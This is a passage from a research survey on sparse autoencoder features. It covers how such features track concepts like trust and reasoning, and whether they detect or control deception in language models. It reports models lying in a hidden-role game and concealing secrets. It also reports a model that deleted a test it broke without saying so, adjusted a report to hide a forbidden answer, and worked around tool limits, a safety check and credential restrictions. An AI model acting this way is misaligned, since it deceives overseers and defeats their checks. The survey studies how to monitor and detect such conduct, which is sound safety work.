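Single SAE features have done worse than probes. In their study of reasoning features, Ma and colleagues tested 248 features that had not responded to inserted words, using texts much like the word-only and concept-only groups, and none passed. For each feature, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had up to ten rounds to find at least three false alarms and three misses. A false alarm was a text without reasoning that activated the feature above half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts, and a miss was a paraphrase of real reasoning that left it below a twentieth of that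 maximum. Many of the features responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

This is good evidence that none of the features tracks reasoning perfectly, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong. A long enough search will find errors in almost any feature. If a feature gave false alarms on only 5 percent of texts without reasoning, Gemini would find three false alarms after about 60 attempts. The four-way test avoids this problem because researchers write the texts before they see how the feature responds.

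Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, looked for features of broader categories, including social life. They first asked 21 models what comes to mind for abstract nouns. The models gave more word associations than people do and fewer emotions and other internal states. The best model's answers correlated with people's at about 0.38, against an estimated ceiling of 0.97 for agreement between groups of people. The models did much better when asked to rate nouns directly on dimensions such as emotion, reaching 0.76 against a ceiling of 0.87. The models seem to know how words relate to experience but don't draw on that knowledge the way people do.

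The researchers then searched for this knowledge in SAEs for two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. They used 425 nouns: 102 social, 110 related to the senses or movement, 101 for internal states and 112 abstract. The search had two stages:

1. Gemini wrote ten sentences for each noun that end with it and make it easy to guess. The researchers deleted the noun and recorded each feature's activation on the last remaining token. A feature became a candidate for a category if its median activation over the ten sentences was above zero for at least five of the category's nouns.
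2. They gave the models prompts asking for properties of other nouns, from a set of 751 that people had rated on 14 dimensions. They then measured the correlation between each candidate's activation and the ratings.

For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. Chance can't explain this, because with 751 nouns, even the best of several thousand irrelevant features would probably have a correlation below 0.2.

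Neither stage fully separates a concept from its vocabulary. In the first, the noun isn't in the text yet, but the model is about to write it, so an active feature may only be helping to choose the next word. In the second, the prompt contains the noun, so the feature may be responding to the word itself. Both stages also test single nouns, so a feature could score well by tracking which words relate to social life without recognising a social situation.

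One of the social features also shows how narrow a feature for a broad category can be. Its automatic label is about family and kinship, and a feature like this could fire on "cousin" but not on "promise". It is the best social feature that Neuronpedia hosts, though not the best overall, and its correlation with the ratings is 0.375, which accounts for about 14 percent of their variation. Chlapanis and colleagues describe the SAE results as exploratory and note that the features are not perfectly specific to their categories.

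### How much context a feature uses

A feature that detects trust in a story has to combine information from many words, while a feature that detects a particular word needs only that word. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) introduces a score based on this difference, which requires no labels or specially written texts.

They take a token on which the feature fires, along with the text before it, up to 128 tokens in all. For each token t, they measure how much a small change in its initial encoding e_t would change the feature's activation f. They convert these influences into shares that add up to 1 and compute their entropy, which is high when the influence is widely spread:

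J_t = ‖∂f / ∂e_t‖²

p_t = J_t / (J_1 + J_2 + … + J_T)

H = −(p_1 log₂ p_1 + p_2 log₂ p_2 + … + p_T log₂ p_T)

The feature's nonlocality is the average of H over the passages, usually 32, on which it fires most strongly. H is 0 bits if all the influence comes from one token and 3 bits if it is spread equally over eight. The maximum for 128 tokens is 7 bits. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for the name "Robert" scores about 1 bit and a feature for expressions of uncertainty scores about 5. The GPT-2 trust feature at layer 0 would score 0, because it depends on only one token.

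To see whether nonlocality measures abstractness, Lin and colleagues repeated the word-insertion test on 100 features related to reasoning in a small DeepSeek model. They then compared features that responded strongly to the inserted words with features that barely responded. In a random pair with one of each, the feature that barely responded had the higher nonlocality 73 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the layer and dictionary. But the averages were close, at 4.0 to 4.4 bits for the strongly responding features and 4.6 to 4.7 for the others. Nonlocality correlated only weakly (0.27) with whether a feature kept firing on paraphrases. The score could help researchers decide which trust features to test first, but it is too imprecise to show what any one of them tracks.

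Other researchers had selected 25 features that help a model resist jailbreaks, in which a user hides a harmful request inside other text. Of these features, 21 had a nonlocality of zero because they fired almost exclusively on the first token of a prompt, where there is no earlier text to draw on. They are therefore unlikely to detect harmful intent, even though the researchers found them by comparing harmful requests with and without the surrounding text.

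Steering with those 21 features, most of which mark where a prompt begins, raised the model's success against one kind of wrapped request from 51 to 91 percent. Steering with the other four left it at 50 percent, and steering in a random direction at the same strength as the 21 raised it to 63 percent.

High nonlocality doesn't guarantee that a feature represents a social concept either. A feature for family trusts in legal documents might draw on a whole page of context. A feature's label is also a poor predictor of its nonlocality score. Two features in Gemma 2 2B, both labeled as relating to conditional language, scored 1.4 and 5.1 bits.

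### Splitting, absorption and differences between runs

A feature can also miss cases because of how the SAE divides up the model's activations. In the simplest example, called splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a general trust feature with several narrower ones, each of which can have perfect specificity and still miss most cases of trust.

Absorption is harder to notice because a general feature remains but does not activate wherever a narrower one does. Chanin and colleagues described it in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and attributed it to the sparsity penalty.

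Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, one for trust in general and one for what is distinctive about trusting a doctor. A story about trust between friends gives the activation x = (1, 0), and a story about a patient trusting a surgeon gives x = (1, 1). The second dimension is never active without the first, because trusting a doctor is a kind of trust.

In one possible dictionary, the trust feature has direction (1, 0) and the doctor feature has direction (0, 1). Both fire on the surgeon story with an activation of 1, and together they reconstruct it exactly. With λ = 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.2.

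In a second dictionary, the trust feature is the same, but the doctor feature has direction (0.71, 0.71), which already includes trust. The doctor feature alone can reconstruct the surgeon story with an activation of 1.41, so the penalty is only 0.14. The penalty for the friends story is 0.1 in both dictionaries. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, as long as the encoder can keep the trust feature inactive on the surgeon story. It can do this by computing ReLU(x_1 − x_2), which is 1 for the friends and 0 for the surgeon.

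This trust feature doesn't fire on passages about doctors, so if they make up 30 of 100 trust passages, its sensitivity can't exceed 70 percent. Every passage on which it fires depicts trust, so neither its top-activating contexts nor its label would reveal the problem. The model still represents trust in the surgeon story, where this feature doesn't fire, because the doctor feature contains that information. Researchers could detect the gap by reporting the trust-only rate separately for friends, doctors, banks and other settings.

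Larger dictionaries may make such gaps more common. Tian and colleagues found that the average sensitivity of features in Gemma 2 2B fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those of about a million. In a separate test of smaller dictionaries, sensitivity fell with size in all seven types of SAE, including one designed to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. Absorption could explain part of the decline, but they did not measure it directly. They also excluded features that fired too rarely or stopped firing on shortened passages. This removed 51 percent of the features in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79 percent in the largest, so the averages cover a smaller share of the largest dictionaries.

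The contents of a dictionary also depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same model and data learn different sets of features when their random starting weights differ. One run might produce a general trust feature while another produces only narrower ones. A researcher who finds a trust feature, or fails to find one, should therefore repeat the search in other dictionaries for the same layer.

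### Mixed and redundant features

Ideally, each feature would represent one concept and each concept would have one feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) builds a framework around this ideal with five criteria: features should not mix unrelated concepts, duplicate each other, leave concepts out or go unused, and only a few should fire at once. Zhang and Wang applied it to more than 600 SAEs and found that the features contributing most to the reconstruction tend to be the worst.

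A feature's dominance here is its average share of all the feature activation on a token. In the typical SAE, the ten features that fire most often, out of thousands, account for 7.8 percent of the total. To test whether each feature has one clear meaning, the study had a language model use the feature's label to predict how three passages would rank by how strongly the feature fires on them. Guessing would get the order right one time in six. The model was right 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 percent for the rest. This difference is small and was not significant for two of the seven types of SAE.

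The results on redundancy are clearer. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Some of these pairs show what the researchers call sharding, in which features with similar directions fire in different contexts. In Pythia-160M, a small model, one feature fires in contexts with "the" and another in contexts with possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. When the researchers added each direction to the model on 18 prompts where neither feature was active, both tended to raise the score of the next word "aim".

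If trust were sharded across several features, steering would make each one look more complete than it is. Suppose one feature fires on trust in family stories and another on trust in business stories, and both add nearly the same direction to the residual stream. Steering with either would affect the model's writing in much the same way. So a successful steering experiment would not show that the feature fires on all kinds of trust, or even half of them.

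### Whether the dictionary preserves the model's predictions

Failing to find a trust feature means little if the dictionary leaves out much of what the model is doing at that layer. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a way to certify that a dictionary keeps enough of it. They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, let the rest of the model run, and see how well it predicts the next token. The certificate is an upper limit on the original model's average prediction loss, R:

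R(original) ≤ R(with SAE) + ε + Δη

Here ε is the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes. The researchers also collect a pool of features active on one body of text, and η is how often new text needs a feature from outside this pool. The constant Δ is the largest difference in loss that a missing feature could cause. In R(with SAE), the model can use only features from the pool. The full certificate adds a margin for limited test data.

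A certificate is informative if its limit is lower than the loss from guessing evenly among all possible tokens, which is 16.97 bits for Llama 3 8B. Of the eight layers tested in that model, layers 20, 24, 28 and 30 could meet this standard with enough data, but layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 could not with any amount. With the reconstruction at layer 4, the model's most likely next token matched the original model's less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent at layer 30. The choice of layer made much less difference in GPT-2.

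The method may partly explain the failures at early layers, because it kept only the 64 strongest features on each token even if the SAE had been trained under a different rule. The standard is also low, since layer 20 met it even though the most likely token matched only 36 percent of the time.

A certificate does not show what individual features mean, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out. A dictionary could also pass without any feature for trust, since trust seldom determines the next word. The method is most useful for ruling out dictionaries that fail badly.

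### Groups of features

A group of features might track a concept that no single feature tracks. Ma and colleagues accept that their results leave this possibility open for reasoning. Splitting and absorption make this more likely, since they spread one concept over several features. Keeman's probes used the whole activation vector, which may be one reason they did so well on scenes without emotion words.

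One way to find the members of such a group is to search for features with similar directions. In the absorption example, the doctor feature has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the trust feature, so a search near the trust feature would probably find it. Together, the two features cover the friends and the surgeon.

But larger groups of features also produce more false positives. If ten features each fire by mistake on 2 percent of texts that don't involve trust, a detector that responds whenever any of them fires could be wrong on up to 20 percent of those texts. Weighting the features can reduce these errors, but with 16,384 features and 400 labelled texts, some weighted sum will almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if it relies on features for names and household objects.

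Researchers should therefore fix the features and weights before running the four-way test, and include settings that weren't used to choose them. A group of features chosen using stories about friends and doctors should also respond when a customer deposits her savings in a bank whose books she can't inspect.

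## Deception features when a model lies

The four-way test covers depictions of a concept but not the model's own conduct. Deceptive conduct is easier to test for than trusting conduct, because researchers often know what information a model had and can compare it with the model's answer.

### A promise to forget

Templeton and colleagues found several features related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet. One, for treacherous turns, fires on complaints about companies that fill a platform with ads once it dominates its market, and about prosecutors who go back on a deal after a confession. Another fires on text about people who hide their strength and bide their time, often for revenge. A third fires on secrecy and discretion.

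The examples show people and companies deceiving each other, not Claude deceiving anyone. Templeton and colleagues were not surprised to find such features, since Claude must have seen many stories of betrayal in training. They thought it more important to learn when the features activate. They also warned that knowing about lies is different from lying, and this applies even when a feature fires on a question about Claude itself. For example, a feature for harmful AI might fire while Claude explains that its developers trained it to be harmless.

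When researchers fixed the secrecy feature at five times its maximum activation, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret. So forcing the feature far above its normal range can cause a lie, but the feature may play no part in the lies Claude tells without steering.

In a case closer to an ordinary lie, researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude normally claims to have done so, although a transformer can't erase a word from the text it is reading. Just before this answer, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. It activates most strongly on text about people who feel torn or in a quandary. When the researchers set this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. Raising a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

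Steering did not give Claude the word or an explanation of how transformers work, so Claude already had the information it needed to answer truthfully. But neither of the two features is a deception feature, and a search of the labels for "lying" would have missed both. The case also involves only one prompt, and Claude's false claim may have been more like playing along with an odd request than planning to mislead.

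### Silent features in a game of lies

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave models a clear motive to lie. They adapted the board game Secret Hitler, in which three Liberals play against a Fascist and a Fascist Leader. The Leader wins if the other players elect it president without knowing its role. Each model played the Leader. It read an invented record of the earlier rounds, which ended with two players asking which party it belonged to. The rules forbid lying in speeches but say that nobody enforces this. The model could confess and probably lose, or claim to be a Liberal.

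All 38 models lied at least once, and the most capable ones, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, lied every time. All six models that played a version with the parties changed to snails and slugs lied too. But in a version with teams called "Truthers" and "Liars", Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted that it was one of the Liars.

The lying rates are hard to interpret. The prompt begins by telling the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so a model that lied was more or less following instructions. As in the stock trader test, it may also have been role-playing. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and some records were lost when a website closed. DeLeeuw and colleagues report that Grok 3 lied in only two of ten trials, but they also note that only two of ten Grok trials remain, so the low rate may count missing records as honest answers. These problems matter little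 for testing features, which requires only some clear lies.

The test used Gemma 2 and its Gemma Scope dictionary. Four features had relevant labels: "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". All four were inactive in most of the lies. Only a fifth feature, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably.

If the labels are accurate, this is not very surprising. A feature for misinformation in the news wouldn't be expected to fire when a player says "I am a Liberal", and a feature for betrayal might fire only on a story in which someone betrays a friend. These would be features for depictions of deception, and the lie itself doesn't depict deception. The labels could also be wrong.

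The secrecy feature may not detect lying either. The game is about hidden roles and secret loyalties, so the feature might fire just as strongly when the player confesses. Comparing honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt would test this.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried to stop the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B with a dashboard from the interpretability company Goodfire. They adjusted more than 100 features with labels related to deception. The model kept claiming to be a snail even when they turned these features down as far as the dashboard allowed. Setting a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to its lowest or highest value also failed to stop the lies. By contrast, they could keep the model from mentioning bananas by adjusting a feature for bananas.

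The banana comparison shows that the dashboard could control what the model wrote about, but a model can lie without writing about deception. A feature for the topic of deception wouldn't promote any of the words in "I am a Snail", so turning the feature down leaves the sentence as likely as before.

The failure has other possible explanations. The dashboard's scale runs from −1 to +1, which is hard to compare with the strengths in other studies. Goodfire's published dictionary for this model covers only layer 50, and the computation that determines the lie might happen in another layer. If many features contribute to the lie, turning down one of them may have little effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a label containing "deception" does not identify a feature that controls lying, but only weak evidence that the dictionary has no features involved in lying.

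### Insider trading without a lie

A second experiment in the same study seems more encouraging. DeLeeuw and colleagues wrote 149 prompts that gave Llama 70B a chance to trade on inside information, and sorted its answers by whether it made the trade, found the trade without making it, or refused. When they plotted the SAE activations on a two-dimensional map that places similar answers close together, trades and refusals formed separate clusters. They concluded that unlabelled features, taken together, carry information about whether a model will follow the rules.

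The features that differed most between the two groups concern quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the features reflect whether an answer places an order, which unlike a refusal has to state a quantity. The same features would probably separate a legal trade from a refusal to trade.

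The comparison also leaves out the manager's question, the part of the stock trader test that prompts a lie. It only contrasts trading with refusing, so even a perfect result would not identify a deception feature. DeLeeuw and colleagues picked the top features from about 65,000 using the same answers they then displayed, so some separation would appear by chance. A better test would compare the same trade made with public and with inside information, and then compare true and false reports to the manager.

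### Features chosen because they change the answer

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, had much more success with steering. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but have a different task. Each layer of a transformer contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. An SAE learns to rebuild the activations it receives, while a transcoder receives the input to an MLP and learns to predict its output:

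MLP(x) ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_F d_F

As in an SAE, only a few of the activations f_i are above zero. Because a transcoder approximates the block, researchers can put it in the block's place and trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones. The result is an attribution graph, which maps these influences from the words of the prompt to the answer.

Lim and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-4B 100 prompts, each containing a random string of characters that the model was told to keep hidden, followed by a user's request for the string. To find candidate features, they started from words such as "hidden" and "private" in the attribution graph and followed the connections towards the answer, noting features whose labels involved secrecy, concealment or negation. They then steered with each candidate. If the model had kept the secret, they lowered the feature to −4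 times its normal activation, and if the model had revealed it, they raised the feature to 6 times its normal activation. They kept the features that reversed the model's behaviour.

This produced a list of 112 "deception features". One appears under three names and two others appear twice, so the list contains 108 distinct features. Only two of the names contain the word "deception". Most refer to secrets, hiding or privacy, and a few refer to revealing things.

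Subtracting the ten most frequent features made the model reveal every secret it had previously kept. Adding them made it keep 21 percent of the secrets it had previously revealed. But it also made the model reveal half of the secrets it had previously kept, which is the opposite of what a deception feature should do.

Calling these "deception" features is partly circular, because Lim and colleagues selected them for changing whether the model revealed the secret. They also evaluated the features on the same kind of prompt they had used to select them. Their controls were other features from the same list, so the comparison can show that some selected features are stronger than others, but not that the selected features are stronger than arbitrary ones. For example, subtracting "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information" together made the model reveal every secret, while subtracting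 other pairs from the top ten made it reveal 46 percent on average.

The labels existed before the steering, so they are not circular. If most features with secrecy labels had reversed the answer and most other features had not, that would be good evidence for the labels. Judging this requires knowing how many candidates failed, because 100 successes in 120 attempts would be much stronger evidence than 100 in 2,000.

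A larger problem is that the study counts any answer that does not reveal the string as deception, including an open refusal such as "I can't share that", which misleads nobody. The features may also work by changing how the model interprets its instructions. For example, subtracting a feature for "hidden" might weaken the instruction to keep the string hidden, so that the model answers the question as it would any other. "Confidentiality" would be a better name for such a feature. To test whether the feature also affects deception, researchers could check whether it makes the model deny having a secret when the model could decline to share it.

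### Instructions to deceive

Researchers often study lies by telling a model to give false answers. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, had models judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as true or false. The prompt either told the model to be honest, told it to be dishonest and judge incorrectly, or gave neither instruction. On simple statements, Llama 3.1 8B was right 97 percent of the time when told to be honest and 10 percent when told to be dishonest. Under all three prompts, a linear probe could predict the model's answer from its activations.

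They then compared the average SAE activations under different prompts. The honest and neutral prompts produced nearly the same pattern in every layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. More than 80 percent of the features active under either prompt were active under both. Under the dishonest prompt, both measures fell sharply between layers 10 and 16. Some individual features were active almost only under one prompt, such as one in layer 16 under the honest prompt and one in layer 32 under the dishonest prompt.

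These features may respond to the words "honest" and "dishonest" in the prompts rather than to honesty and deception themselves. Activations were similar for the honest and neutral prompts, which shows that words such as "truthful" do not change them much, although "dishonest" and "incorrectly" still could. The features might also represent reversing an answer. If the user said that the word "True" now means "false", the model would have to do the same reversal without deceiving anyone, and the features might activate just as strongly. Long and colleagues also did not test whether changing the features changes the answers.

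*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested whether the lies a model tells on instruction resemble those it tells without being asked. The study used Llama 3.1 70B and examined probes and directions in the full activations rather than SAE features. In the spontaneous cases, the prompt gave the model a fact and a reason to hide or misstate it, without telling it to do so. Another language model judged which answers were deceptive, and agreed with a human about 85 percent of the time on fabrications and 82 percent on omissions.

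Luikham trained probes on either spontaneous or instructed lies and tested them on the other kind, measuring balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. Probes trained on spontaneous lies reached 98 percent on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies reached at best 89 percent on spontaneous ones, compared with 93 percent for probes trained and tested on spontaneous lies. Directions for the two kinds of lie had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, while unrelated directions would have about 0.01.

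This overlap makes instructed lies worth studying, but the differences matter when the task is harder. One classifier was trained to tell fabrications, omissions and honest answers apart using instructed answers. It recognised only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions. A feature that Long and colleagues found with explicit instructions could therefore miss many of the lies that safety researchers care about.

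The best token for detecting a lie also differed from the best token for finding a steering direction. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to answer, a probe could barely predict whether a spontaneous lie would follow. Yet directions taken from that token worked best for steering. If SAE features behave similarly, selecting them by steering, as Lim and colleagues did, may not find the best ones for monitoring.

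Luikham's comparison with random directions is also relevant to their study. Steering with random directions turned 35 percent of the spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, while steering with the direction from instructed lies turned 97 percent. Part of the 35 percent may come from ordinary variation between answers, because Luikham picked cases where the model had lied the first time. Even so, a feature that reverses an answer once or twice may have nothing to do with deception.

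### Detecting lies with all the features at once

When a few labelled features fail to activate during a lie, other features in the dictionary may still reveal it. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested this by training probes on all 131,072 features of a dictionary for Gemma 2 27B, and on the full activations from the same layer. Bad feature labels don't affect these probes, because training sets the weight of each feature.

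They trained the probes on 1,000 examples from a separate dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four kinds of lie. The table gives the AUROC for their standard linear probe. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the model lies about | Full activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about itself, such as whether it is an AI | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
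| The answer to a multiple-choice question about a dangerous subject | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The SAE features and the full activations both detected lies poorly. Only lies about the model's own nature were detected clearly better than chance. In the last row, the probes tended to rate the lies as more honest than the truth. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents these lies in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. A simpler possibility is that the probes learned something other than deception. For instance, a false denial of dangerous knowledge is cautious, and a probe might score cautious answers as more honest.

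Some of the information was present. Moustafa and colleagues also asked the model whether its last answer was deceptive, filled in "No" as its reply, and trained a new probe on half of each test set. On the other half, these probes scored between 0.61 and 0.92 with either kind of input. Differences in topic or style within each set may explain part of these scores, but the results suggest that the main difficulty is finding a signal that works for different kinds of lie. Using SAE features did not solve that problem. The experiment covers only one layer of one model, and Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether the small differences were statistically significant.

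### Monitoring a model during training

Features can still be useful if they occasionally point people to misconduct that they would otherwise have missed. Anthropic used them in this way while training Claude Mythos Preview, as it explained in the model's system card, a report on its safety tests, in April 2026. The monitoring covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. It worked as follows:

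1. An automated system wrote contrastive prompts for a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. Anthropic used these to choose SAE features, and added others that it had noticed while investigating individual transcripts.
2. It regularly sampled transcripts from training and recorded the highest activation of each feature in each transcript.
3. It flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the 99th percentile of a comparison set.
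4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. Anthropic discarded the groups where a feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story about it.
5. It filtered the remaining groups for worrying behaviour, and people read the most serious ones.

The fourth step removes mentions and depictions so that reviewers can focus on conduct. This step is needed because a 99th-percentile threshold flags about 1 percent of ordinary transcripts for each feature. With 50 independent features, about 39 percent of ordinary transcripts would be flagged at least once. Separating role-play from real deception is known to be hard in this kind of monitoring, and an earlier Anthropic system card has a section on "internal conflation of roleplay with deception".

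Some of the flagged transcripts did show behavior that Anthropic wanted to know about. In one, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model looked for information about how its work would be graded. In another, features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active while the model worked around limits on its tools. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems that the monitoring revealed, but did not train the model directly on the feature activations. Doing so could have taught the model to behave the same way without activating the features.

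This is consistent with the failure in *The Secret Agenda*. DeLeeuw and colleagues tested sensitivity by checking known lies, and found that the features usually did not activate. Anthropic looked for misconduct in transcripts where the features were active, so a feature that missed nine lies out of ten could still have been useful. The number of cases that the monitoring missed is unknown.

Anthropic's approach also had several advantages. Anthropic chose features by how they responded to contrastive prompts, whereas DeLeeuw and colleagues relied on labels. It trained its SAE on a version of the model that had already had some of this later training. It judged each case by reading what the model did, so the features only had to be accurate enough to shortlist transcripts.

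One transcript gives direct evidence of a gap in the SAE dictionary. In it, the model deleted a test that it had broken and did not mention this in its report. Anthropic also used its activation verbalizer, a separate model trained to describe activations in words. On about 10 percent of the tokens, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to how a grader would judge the work, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for this. It suspects that the dictionary was too small. The verbalizer can produce false details, but Anthropic trusted it here because the same theme kept appearing.

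Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes the same kind of monitoring, with less explanation of the method.

### Reading a name into a known event

Once reviewers know that a model has misbehaved, they can easily find features whose names fit the misbehavior. In Claude 3 Sonnet, up to about 300 features were active on a typical token. At that rate, a transcript of 10,000 tokens would contain up to 3 million activations. A few of them would probably belong to features with sinister names even if the model did nothing wrong.

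In one of Anthropic's examples, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, which was a valid solution. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model reasoned about this workaround, and Anthropic concluded that the model represented the action as morally wrong. But the feature might also be active when someone admits that a plan is not ideal. If a feature for resourcefulness had been active instead, the same transcript could have been an example of creative problem-solving.

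Some of the other cases are more convincing because they include a comparison. In one, an earlier version of the model accidentally found an answer it had been told not to look up. No worrying features were active during the search that exposed the answer. Features related to cheating became active once it appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion became active when the model adjusted its report to hide what it knew. This change within a single transcript is harder to attribute to carelessly chosen feature names. However, the model also wrote that its result should not look implausibly precise, so the features may have responded to that reasoning and added little to what a reader could already see in the text.

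In another case, features for secrecy and evasion fired while the model wrote a comment that mentioned neither, which is better evidence that they respond to more than vocabulary. The comment was part of a plan to get around a safety check, but the activation verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered the plan legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong.

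Anthropic is less careful in the summary of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, which says that features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion indicated that earlier versions "were aware their actions were deceptive". A concealment feature could be active because the model is hiding something, without representing that this would deceive someone. The summary also says that clear cover-ups occurred in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Anthropic's coding tool. If a feature flagged 1 percent of a million such transcripts, reviewers would have to check 10,000 to find at most one clear case.

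A fairer test of the feature names would choose the features in advance and compare transcripts in which the model takes the same action with and without permission. Anthropic did something similar for emotions, comparing activations before destructive actions with those before harmless ones in otherwise similar transcripts. Reviewers could also guess from the features alone which transcripts contain misconduct.

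Even an accurately named feature may not predict what the model will do next. Anthropic steered with a feature for unsafe and risky code in a case where the model had searched for credentials it was not supposed to have. Lowering the feature made the model continue by ordinary means instead of searching. Raising it also reduced the searching, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. The feature could therefore be highly active both when a model is about to break a rule and when it is about to refuse.

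## What steering a feature shows about its name

Researchers often use steering to check a feature's name. If raising a "coffee" feature makes a model write about coffee, they conclude that the name is right. As Jørgensen and Hansen argue in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a label based on example passages may reflect a quirk of those passages, whereas steering shows experimentally what the feature causes. But a typical check uses one feature at one strength on a few prompts, and changing any of these can change the result. Steering also doesn't show what makes the feature fire, which may differ from what the feature makes the model write.

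### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering results on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. A coffee feature in layer 18 behaved as its label suggested. It fired on words for coffee in English, German and Japanese. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. Raising the feature changed the answer to coffee. Lowering it stopped the model from naming coffee when the prompt described the drink as a breakfast staple from Brazil.

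A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" actually responded to the letters "coff", so it also fired on "coffin". The researchers turned this feature down and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model wrote "casket" where it had previously written "coffin", so steering had suppressed the word without changing the meaning.

The same test would work for a trust feature. Researchers could lower the feature while the model continues a story about a woman and her neighbour. If the model stops writing "trust" but still has the woman hand her keys to the neighbour, the feature controls the use of the word.

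Other results depended on the steering strength. At a strength of 1, a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and it produced tennis only at 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at 5, but tea at 6 and 8. A pigeon feature changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, not a pigeon, at all three strengths tried.

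These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because Ronge and colleagues fixed the random seed and show only one continuation per setting. Almost any disturbance could make a model switch from one popular sport to another. Comparing many continuations per setting with some steered in random directions would show whether the tennis feature promotes soccer.

Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it had little effect. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but steered the model differently. Context also affected when features fired. One feature that was supposedly about wine and coffee fired on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" by itself.

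### The steering grid

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen propose testing a feature on a grid. The columns are positive and negative steering strengths. The rows are what researchers add to the residual stream: the feature's direction alone, several features' directions together, or a random direction that disturbs the stream by the same amount. Researchers usually check a feature's name by testing only one cell of this grid, which is one type of addition at one strength.

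They tested a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because many of the answers that activated it most began with a statement such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model eight questions about itself, including "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 answers to each question at every steering strength. For comparison with those strengths, the residual stream has an average length of about 1,577 on their prompts.

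| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Lowering a disclaimer feature reduced disclaimers, as expected. Raising it should not have reduced them, but they also disappeared at the highest strength, +500, where the model often adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher and described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Someone who tested only negative strengths would have considered the label confirmed.

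A fall in disclaimers means little if the model can no longer write coherently, so the grid also needs coherence checks. The usual check, which looks for very short answers and words repeated many times in a row, found no problems at +500. However, the variety of words in the answers had fallen to 46 percent of its normal level. Only 12 of the 96 answers had a varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word sequence, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Another common check measures how probable the text is under the unsteered model, but this can be misleading because repetitive text is easy to predict.

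Steering a second feature, for metaphysical questions, shows how broken text can look like a change of meaning. At +1,000, philosophical vocabulary almost disappeared, but 89 percent of the answers were word loops or nonsense.

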